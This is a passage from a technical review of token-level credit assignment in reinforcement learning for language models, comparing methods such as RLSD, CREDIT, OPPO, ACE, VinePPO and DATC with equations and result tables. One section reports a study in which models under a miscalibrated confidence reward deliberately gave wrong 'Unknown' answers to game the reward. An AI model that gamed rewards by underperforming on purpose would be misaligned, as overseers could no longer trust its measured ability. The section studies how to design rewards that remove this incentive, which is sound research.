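| B, then a bad token | 40% | Wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The offset changes neither the ranking of tokens at any state nor the average update, but it lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.36. A raw score therefore does not need to separate right from wrong to produce the same average update.

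Centering removes the offset, and Nguyen and colleagues centered the scores behind their main result. A weaker version of their claim then holds. If a score ranks the tokens at every state by their chance of success, its centered total must be higher on average for right responses than for wrong ones to the same problem. This follows because the outcome minus the starting value is the sum of the advantages. A centered score averages zero at each state, so it is uncorrelated with the advantages at all other positions. At its own position, the score and the advantage rise together, so its correlation with the outcome can't be negative.

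This argument doesn't fully cover the study's measurement. It assumes the hint is fixed before the response is generated, but these hints were written afterwards. It also concerns average totals for one problem, while the reported AUC used capped scores, averaged over tokens and pooled across problems. And a score that is right at a few important tokens and random elsewhere could have an AUC near 0.5 but still help training, which averages over many responses. An AUC of 0.505 is therefore a good reason to be suspicious of the score, but the training results are stronger evidence that it was harmful.

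A model can also get a high AUC without putting credit on the right tokens. When the prompt contains the correct answer, the final answer token alone could separate right responses from wrong ones. This might explain why the AUC for biology was higher without a reasoning trace, since the answer then makes up a larger share of the response.

### Using the score only to adjust a verified outcome

Yang and colleagues propose RLSD, in which the outcome decides whether a token's advantage is positive or negative, and the log-ratio only adjusts its size. If $A$ is the response's GRPO advantage, each token gets

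$$\hat A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\operatorname{clip}(w_t,\ 0.8,\ 1.2)\big], \qquad w_t = e^{\operatorname{sign}(A)\,d_t}$$

The clip function limits the weight $w_t$ to between 0.8 and 1.2. Tokens that the answer makes more probable get extra credit in a correct response, and tokens that it makes less probable get extra blame in a wrong one. The token "Sydney", with a log-ratio of −3.40, has a weight of about 30, which the clip function reduces to 1.2. If the response's advantage is −0.58 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the token's advantage becomes −0.64.

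Training the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with RLSD raised its average accuracy on five visual reasoning benchmarks from 51.5% to 56.2%. The average reached 53.9% with GRPO, 52.7% with SDPO and 52.9% with a simple sum of the GRPO and self-distillation losses.

The 2.3-point lead over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment. The researchers start $\lambda$ at 0.5 and reduce it to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, so no token's advantage changes by more than 10%, and the last 150 steps are ordinary GRPO. The paper does not report how much results vary between repeated runs, so the lead needs replication.

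The hidden answer can affect the direction of training on average, although Yang and colleagues also claim that it can't. Their claim holds only for each individual token in each response. Suppose a phrase such as "Wait, let me check" appears equally often in right and wrong responses, and the teacher gives it a lower probability because the answer is already visible. If half the responses are right, GRPO gives the phrase an advantage of +1 in right responses and −1 in wrong ones, which cancel. RLSD can change these to +0.9 and −1.1, so training makes the phrase less likely even though it has no effect on the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that positive weights averaging 1 can still change the expected update.

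Their experiments also show that keeping the outcome's sign isn't enough. Three of the five failed versions had a rule that stopped the token score from reversing that sign. However, the score in those runs could change an advantage by up to 0.5, far more than RLSD allows.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tasks with several rewards. A database query, for example, may earn separate rewards for its format, for running without errors and for returning the right result. For each reward, the paper's method, MRTPO, rescores the response with and without the information used to check that reward, such as the database's error message. The tokens whose predictions change most get most of that reward's advantage. In one example, the penalty falls mainly on the name of a table that doesn't exist.

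| Training | Average query accuracy, 3B model | Average query accuracy, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 65.4 | 70.9 |
| Separate rewards, spread evenly over tokens | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Plain self-distillation | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| MRTPO | 68.6 | 73.2 |

The second and third methods in this table don't use self-distillation. The fairest comparison is between MRTPO and separate rewards spread evenly, because they differ mainly in how they distribute credit. MRTPO leads by 1.3 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger.

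### Subtracting what the teacher would favor for any problem

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, identify another source of misplaced credit. They assume that the predictions with and without the feedback $z$ belong to a single consistent probability model. Bayes' rule then gives

$$d_t = \log P(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) - \log P(z \mid x, y_{<t})$$

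Under this assumption, a token gets credit for making the feedback more predictable. This resembles assigning credit to steps based on the likelihood of a known answer, but the model never has to predict the answer. Two passes through a network with different prompts may not satisfy the assumption, so the identity is an interpretation that isn't guaranteed to hold.

A token can make the feedback more predictable without helping to solve the problem. In one programming example, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" earned about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues' method, CREDIT, therefore also scores each token with an unrelated problem $x'$ in place of the real one, while keeping the response and the feedback the same:

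$$R_t = d_t - \lambda \log \pi(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}, z)$$

With the default $\lambda$ of 0.1, a token that has a probability of 0.9 under the unrelated problem gains 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.001 gains 0.69. CREDIT therefore gives a bonus to tokens that are specific to the problem, including wrong ones, so it still depends on the original log-ratio to distinguish correct tokens from wrong ones.

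Averaged over four science subjects and tool use, CREDIT raised accuracy from SDPO's 66.0% to 67.0% with Qwen3-8B, and from 63.8% to 68.2% with OLMo-3-7B. More than half of the OLMo-3-7B gain came from biology, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.1%, each with a margin of error of more than 11 points. On LiveCodeBench, CREDIT scored 49.8%, compared with 48.1% for SDPO, and each training step took about 1% longer. Larger values of $\lambda$ steadily lowered accuracy.

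CREDIT and SDPO beat GRPO by wide margins in this study, but the study's GRPO baseline looks weak. GRPO reached only 29.4% on biology with Qwen3-8B, whereas Hübotter and colleagues had reached 59.9% with the same model and dataset after five hours of training.

### Accumulating evidence along the response

The methods so far score each token without considering how likely success already was. A log-ratio of 1.39 raises the chance of success by 30 points if it starts at 50%, but by less than 1 point if it starts at 99%. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, therefore keep a running estimate. They start with the log-odds $\ell_0$ of the group's success rate and add each token's log-ratio in turn. The advantage is the resulting change in the estimated chance of success:

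$$A_t = \sigma(\ell_t + d_t) - \sigma(\ell_t), \qquad \ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + d_t$$

If the log-ratios were exact, these advantages would be exact and would add up to the outcome minus the starting chance of success. An exact log-ratio compares a token's probability given success with its probability given failure, but OPPO uses the ordinary prediction in place of the failure distribution. For the token that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, even a perfect teacher would give a log-ratio of 0.47 instead of 1.39. The estimated chance of success would rise only to 0.62, and the token would get an advantage of 0.12 instead of 0.30. The approximation is best when failure is nearly certain, because the ordinary prediction is then almost the same as the failure distribution.

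OPPO also replaces the sign of each advantage with the sign of the response's outcome. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct without parts of the method.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | 76.0 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 41.6 |
| Without the running estimate | 74.5 | 55.8 | 46.8 | 40.0 |
| Without the outcome's sign | 71.8 | 51.0 | 43.0 | 38.5 |
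| Log-ratio without running estimate or limits on extreme values | 73.6 | 55.0 | 46.5 | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 39.2 |

The log-ratio on its own barely improved on GRPO, and on AIME 2024 the difference was 0.1 points. Without the outcome's sign, accuracy fell below GRPO's on every benchmark, and the training reward collapsed after about 150 steps. The running estimate seems to help most with long responses. On MATH-500 responses of more than 1,024 tokens, OPPO's accuracy was 62.8% and GRPO's was 52.0%, while on responses of up to 256 tokens they were 89.2% and 88.5%.

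However, using only the size of the change can reinforce mistakes. When a correct response recovers from an error, the error causes a large drop in the estimated chance of success, and OPPO turns this drop into a large positive advantage. Training then reinforces the error as strongly as a step that raised the estimate by the same amount. RLSD would still give the error positive credit, but less than the surrounding tokens.

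## Correcting confident errors during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can fail to correct a confident error even when the verifier grades every answer accurately. It compares a policy's responses with one another, and a policy that nearly always makes the same mistake rarely produces a better response for comparison. When training does penalize the error, it usually penalizes the whole response rather than the specific mistake.

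### Why the push on a confident error is weak

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the size of the correction for a policy with a separate logit for every option. For a single choice, the expected push on the logit of option $a$ is its probability times its advantage:

$$\pi(a)\big[r(a) - \bar r\big], \qquad \bar r = \sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$$

Suppose a model chooses between a right answer that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. The table shows the push on the wrong answer, the number of updates until both answers are equally likely (with exact gradients and a step size of 1), and the chance that all eight samples in a group are wrong.

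| Probability of the wrong answer | Expected push | Updates to reach 0.5 | Chance that all eight samples are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 7 | 43% |
| 0.99 | −0.0099 | 56 | 92% |
| 0.999 | −0.0010 | 509 | 99% |

When the error has probability 0.99, the push is 25 times weaker than at 0.5, because the error's reward is then barely below average. The right answer's reward is far above average, but the model samples it so rarely that its expected push is no larger.

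The first two results use exact averages, so sampling noise does not affect them. In a simulation with exact gradients, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports that a policy with a bad starting point spent about 8 million updates near an inferior choice. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.2 made it converge much faster. A bonus that strong would not suit a language model, though, because with one right token in a vocabulary of 50,000, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus would choose that token only 0.3% of the time.

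*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) extends the result to language models. If the rewards for a prompt have a small standard deviation, its expected gradient is close to zero, including with PPO. Optimizers that rescale gradients do not solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch and the prompt's share stays negligible.

### Groups that contain only the error

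GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which makes rare successes count for more. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update when $k$ of $G$ responses are right:

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-likelihood for right and wrong responses. With one right response out of eight, the coefficient is 0.33, compared with a maximum of 0.5 for an even split. A single right response is therefore enough for a substantial update, but if all eight are wrong, the update is zero.

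If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.99, GRPO learns nothing from about 12 of every 13 groups of eight. It would take 69 samples to have an even chance of seeing one right answer. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would give no update on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, although this includes groups in which every answer is right. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more prompts to replace them. This makes better use of each batch but leaves the confident error alone. (Self-distillation can avoid the problem, because it can raise the probability of a token that the policy did not write.)

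*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixed advantages of +1 for every right response and −1 for every wrong one, regardless of the other responses in the group. The experiments trained Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school mathematics. In one logged GRPO run with groups of four, 55% of the groups were entirely wrong and another 14.5% were entirely right.

| Training | Accuracy, groups of four | Accuracy, groups of eight |
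|---|---|---|
| GRPO-style advantages | 28.4 | 81.7 |
| Fixed advantages | 73.8 | 85.8 |

The model scored 25.5% before training. Larger groups removed most of GRPO's disadvantage, as the theory predicts, but also doubled the number of responses.

Fixed advantages do little to strengthen the average push on a confident error. They are equivalent to doubling the reward and subtracting a constant, and the constant doesn't change the expected update. A wrong answer with probability 0.99 therefore gets an average push of −0.0198. GRPO with groups of eight averages −0.026, but all of it comes from the 8% of groups that contain a right answer. Nie and colleagues conclude that the number of groups that produce an update matters more than the update's average size.

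When every answer in a group is wrong, the group also gives no information about which alternative is right. Suppose the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.99, Melbourne 0.008 and the correct answer, Canberra, 0.002. An update against Sydney raises Melbourne's logit four times as much as Canberra's. In the experiments, fixed advantages raised the accuracy of single attempts by 11.9 points, but raised the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points. Training mostly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already find.

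Even in groups with a right answer, GRPO penalizes habitual errors least. If only one of eight responses is right, each wrong response gets an advantage of −0.38. If seven are right, the single wrong one gets −2.65. Every token in a wrong response gets the same penalty, which matters most in long tasks. Zhang cites a software engineering setup in which agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. In a failed attempt of that length, a bad tool call on the third turn would be penalized no more than each of the dozens of sound actions after it.

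### Larger penalties for errors that training reinforced

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, keep GRPO's comparison within groups but increase the penalty for wrong responses that have become more likely. Their method is called ACE, for asymmetric confidence-aware error penalty. It scores each wrong response by its log-ratio between the policy and the reference model:

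$$c = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Apart from the factor $\beta$, this is the reward in DPO, but here a high score increases the penalty. If $\hat A$ is the ordinary negative advantage of a wrong response, ACE replaces it with

$$\hat A\,\big[1 + \alpha \log(1 + e^{c})\big]$$

Right responses keep their ordinary advantages. The score separates three kinds of error, shown here with the default $\alpha = 1$.

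| Kind of error | What training did to its probability | Example score | Penalty multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Raised it | 2 | 3.13 |
| Exploratory | Left it about the same | 0 | 1.69 |
| Self-correcting | Lowered it | −3 | 1.05 |

Xu and colleagues trained three models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at least once in 1, 8 or 32 attempts.

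| Model and test | 1 attempt: GRPO | 1 attempt: ACE | 8 attempts: GRPO | 8 attempts: ACE | 32 attempts: untrained | 32 attempts: GRPO | 32 attempts: ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.2 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 69.4 | 70.1 | 82.5 | 84.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 52.9 | 54.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
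| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 33.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 22.5 | 24.7 | 19.6 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

With one attempt, the gains on MATH-500 are about as large as the margins of error. With 32 attempts they are 2 to 3 points, which suggests that ACE preserves more variety in the model's answers. Training with GRPO lowered all three models' MATH-500 scores with 32 attempts. ACE roughly made up this loss for the two Qwen models but not for Llama. DAPO without ACE reached similar scores, and adding ACE raised its MATH-500 scores with 32 attempts by another 1.2 to 1.7 points.

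The log-ratio score measures a change in confidence, so it can be near zero for the most confident errors. If a pretrained model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and training doesn't change it, the score is zero and ACE classes the error as exploratory. If training raises the probability to 0.99, the score is still only 0.10. A wrong answer that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 scores 2.3, although the policy hardly ever gives it. ACE also multiplies GRPO's advantage, which is zero when every response in the group is wrong, so those errors still get no penalty.

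A wrong response can have a positive score even if training did not reinforce the mistake itself. As a policy moves away from its reference model, the average log-ratio of its own samples becomes positive. Some of a wrong response's score may come from a layout or phrase that became more common during training and also appears in correct responses.

Dividing by length weakens the method further. The definition adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens, but the experiments divide the sum by the number of tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-likelihood of a wrong 1,000-token response by 20 nats, making it about 485 million times more likely. Its average score is 0.02, so the term that ACE multiplies by $\alpha$ is

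$$\log(1 + e^{0.02}) \approx 0.703$$

The penalty is only 0.6% larger than it would be at a score of zero, where it is 0.693. Without the division, it would be 20. To reach an average score of 2, as in the example of an overconfident error, a typical token would have to become 7.4 times as probable. That is impossible for any token whose probability was already above 0.14.

For long responses, the version of ACE in these experiments therefore nearly multiplies every wrong response's penalty by 1.7. The ablations do not include a run with a constant multiplier, which would show how much the confidence score adds. They do include a version that uses $\max(0, c)$, which would add almost nothing to the penalty at scores this small. That version still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 with 32 attempts from 91.3% to 93.1%, compared with 94.3% for ACE. Either the scores were often larger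 than in this example, or part of the improvement has another cause.

Xu and colleagues also prove that ACE approximates a KL penalty applied only to overconfident errors. The approximation requires scores well above zero, so it mostly does not apply to scores divided by length.

### Rewards for an honest statement of confidence

Another approach trains a model to report how sure it is. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the model gives an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. One of their rewards uses the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. It pays $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

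$$2pc - c^2$$

This is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore earns the most reward by stating its true chance of success, and earns more if it is right more often.

This reward can produce an update in groups where an ordinary outcome reward gives none. Suppose all eight responses name Sydney, but some state a confidence of 0.9 and others 0.1. Those stating 0.9 earn −0.81 and those stating 0.1 earn −0.01, so GRPO can update on the difference. But the responses differ only in stated confidence, so training lowers that confidence and does little to make Canberra more likely. The reward affects the answer only once the policy samples a better one, which makes it more useful for warning people about an error than for removing it.

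The relative weight of correctness and calibration matters. If the Brier term counts double, the best expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model can then do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, for a reward of zero. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The table shows their results from training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions about supplied documents, some of which they had removed.

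| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness plus double Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the double weight, accuracy fell by 16% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up where it was least likely to succeed. In runs with this kind of reward, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

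To avoid the problem, Tan and colleagues derive a test for any pair of smooth rewards, $f(c)$ for right answers and $g(c)$ for wrong ones. A model has no incentive to fail on purpose or to misstate its confidence if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

and a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. The ordinary Brier reward passes, since both fractions equal −2.

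Compared with correctness-only training, rewards that pass this test made stated confidence more accurate and mostly left the accuracy of answers about the same. Correctness-only training produced the most overconfident models. One exception was a reward with especially severe penalties for overconfidence, which lowered accuracy on the easier questions of one mathematics dataset from 53.1% to 33.1%. The study used only small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

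A reward can also change the answer by allowing the model to abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives each question a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer receives a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At a target of 0.99 the penalty is 99, and such questions can dominate the policy update. Multiplying all three rewards by $1-t$ limits the penalty to at most 1 without changing this threshold. A confidently wrong model may learn to abstain this way, but it won't learn the right answer.

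### Credit from sampled continuations

None of these rewards identifies which tokens made a wrong response wrong. The log-ratio scores in earlier sections are meant to do this, but they depend on the probability a model assigns to the text. VinePPO avoids this dependence by sampling continuations, but its training iterations are slower.

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked VinePPO's value estimates against the average outcome of 256 continuations, which they treated as the true value. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.05 of that average. VinePPO's estimates were accurate 70% to 90% of the time. The accuracy of PPO's value network started much lower and gradually reached 65%.

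These figures partly reflect how many steps are easy to judge. With nine continuations, an estimate cannot be within 0.05 of a true value of one half, so most of the accurate estimates must come from steps where success was nearly certain or nearly impossible. VinePPO's errors also shrank toward the end of a solution, where the outcome is more certain, while the value network's errors grew.

The value network compared possible next steps poorly, but the usual diagnostic did not reveal this. The network's predictions accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in final rewards, which normally indicates good training. A network can do well on this measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps in the same solution.

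Using more continuations improved accuracy and reduced total training time. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, nine worked better than three, and three better than one. Each iteration took longer, but the updates were less noisy.

When a model makes a confident error, sampling continuations only prevents sound steps from sharing the blame. If five sound steps leave the chance of success unchanged and the sixth lowers it from 0.5 to 0.01, the sixth step gets the penalty. But if the policy reaches a point where it writes the wrong answer, Sydney, 99% of the time, there is a 91% chance that all nine continuations sampled from that point fail. When they all fail, the estimated advantage of Sydney is zero, as in a GRPO group without a right answer.

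### Predicting value from other attempts

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this sampling with prediction. Its value model is a language model that receives up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. For every token of a new response, it predicts the chance that the response will succeed. The other attempts show which final answers are right and what mistakes the policy tends to make.

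The context has to exclude the response being scored. When it included the response and its outcome, the value model learned to repeat that outcome at every token. Its training loss fell to zero, but no token got any credit because the predicted value never changed.

To test the predictions, Manvi and colleagues chose nine points in each of 16 responses and sampled eight continuations from each point. The table gives the average squared error.

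| Value model | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without other attempts | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| With other attempts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The model without other attempts in its context is a weak baseline, since always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. Still, the improvement is large at every stage. In a separate test, doubling the number of attempts in the context lowered the prediction loss by about 10%.

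Next, they used the values to train Qwen3-1.7B with PPO on 1,024 responses. A PPO setting determines how advantages are calculated. At one extreme, they depend mostly on the final outcome, and the value model only supplies a baseline. At the other, each token's advantage is the change in predicted value.

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 |
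| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 |
| PPO, ordinary values, mostly final outcome | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 |
| PPO, in-context values, mostly final outcome | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 |
| PPO, ordinary values, changes in value only | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 |
| PPO, in-context values, changes in value only | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 |

Better values made little difference when the final outcome dominated, but they changed the result from the worst to the best when the algorithm relied entirely on values. The two runs in the last rows differ only in the value model, so their results are strong evidence that credit for individual tokens can help.

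The method needs more data and computation than the count of 1,024 training responses suggests, because the value model also needs other attempts at each problem and separate training on a large set of graded responses. Its long context also takes extra memory. The study tested one small model on mathematics, and the value model stayed fixed while the policy changed.

The problems also suit the method because each one had both right and wrong attempts. A value model whose context contains only wrong attempts has much less information. If the answer in every attempt is Sydney, the model may classify Sydney as wrong, but it has no correct attempt to show that Canberra is right.

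### Credit from a reward model's gradients

For chat and other tasks without checkable answers, the gradients of an explicit reward model can also be used to divide credit among tokens. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduce a four-step method for this called DATC.

1. The reward model scores the response, and GRPO computes the advantage $A$ from the scores of the group.
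2. One backward pass through the reward model estimates how its score would change if each token's input vector moved slightly.
3. DATC combines this with the policy's probabilities to estimate $d_t$, how much the score would rise if the policy became more likely to write token $t$.
4. Tokens whose update should raise the score most get a larger share of the advantage.

For a response of $T$ tokens, the advantage of each token is

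$$\hat A_t = A\,T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{A d_s/\tau}}$$

The weights average 1, and in the main experiments each one stays between 1/4 and 4. The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal they are. In a response with a negative advantage, a token gets a larger penalty if making it less likely should raise the score. In one example, a response claims without good evidence that a search engine is Google, and the word "Google" gets much of the penalty.

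DATC increased total GPU time by 5.7% to 9.1% and requires a reward model that uses the same tokens as the policy. Hu and colleagues tested DATC on general chat instructions with two model families, and another language model judged the results. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval: GRPO | AlpacaEval: DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
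| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

The gain is large for the Qwen base model and within the variation between runs for the Qwen instruct model.

In one ablation, the researchers shuffled DATC's weights among the tokens of each response, a comparison that the experiments with DPO scores lacked. With the Qwen base model, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below GRPO's 37.4%. The benefit therefore depends on which tokens get which weights, not just on having unequal weights.

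This doesn't establish that the weights measure each token's true contribution. Zhang argues that such estimates remain proxies until someone checks them against continuations or direct interventions, and the DATC experiments evaluate the weights only through the policies trained with them. The estimate also assumes that the reward changes linearly as one token turns into another, which may not hold for a change as large as replacing a word. If the reward model favors Sydney, its gradients will too.

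DATC also gives little weight to confident errors. With two options, if the sampled token has probability $p$ and the reward model's estimated score for it exceeds that of the alternative by $\Delta$, then $d_t$ is proportional to

$$2p(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $0.25\Delta$, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about $0.0002\Delta$. The estimate describes the update correctly, since one step can hardly change a choice the policy makes 99% of the time. But as a result, DATC will assign most of the penalty to tokens where the policy is less certain, even if the confident token is the mistake.
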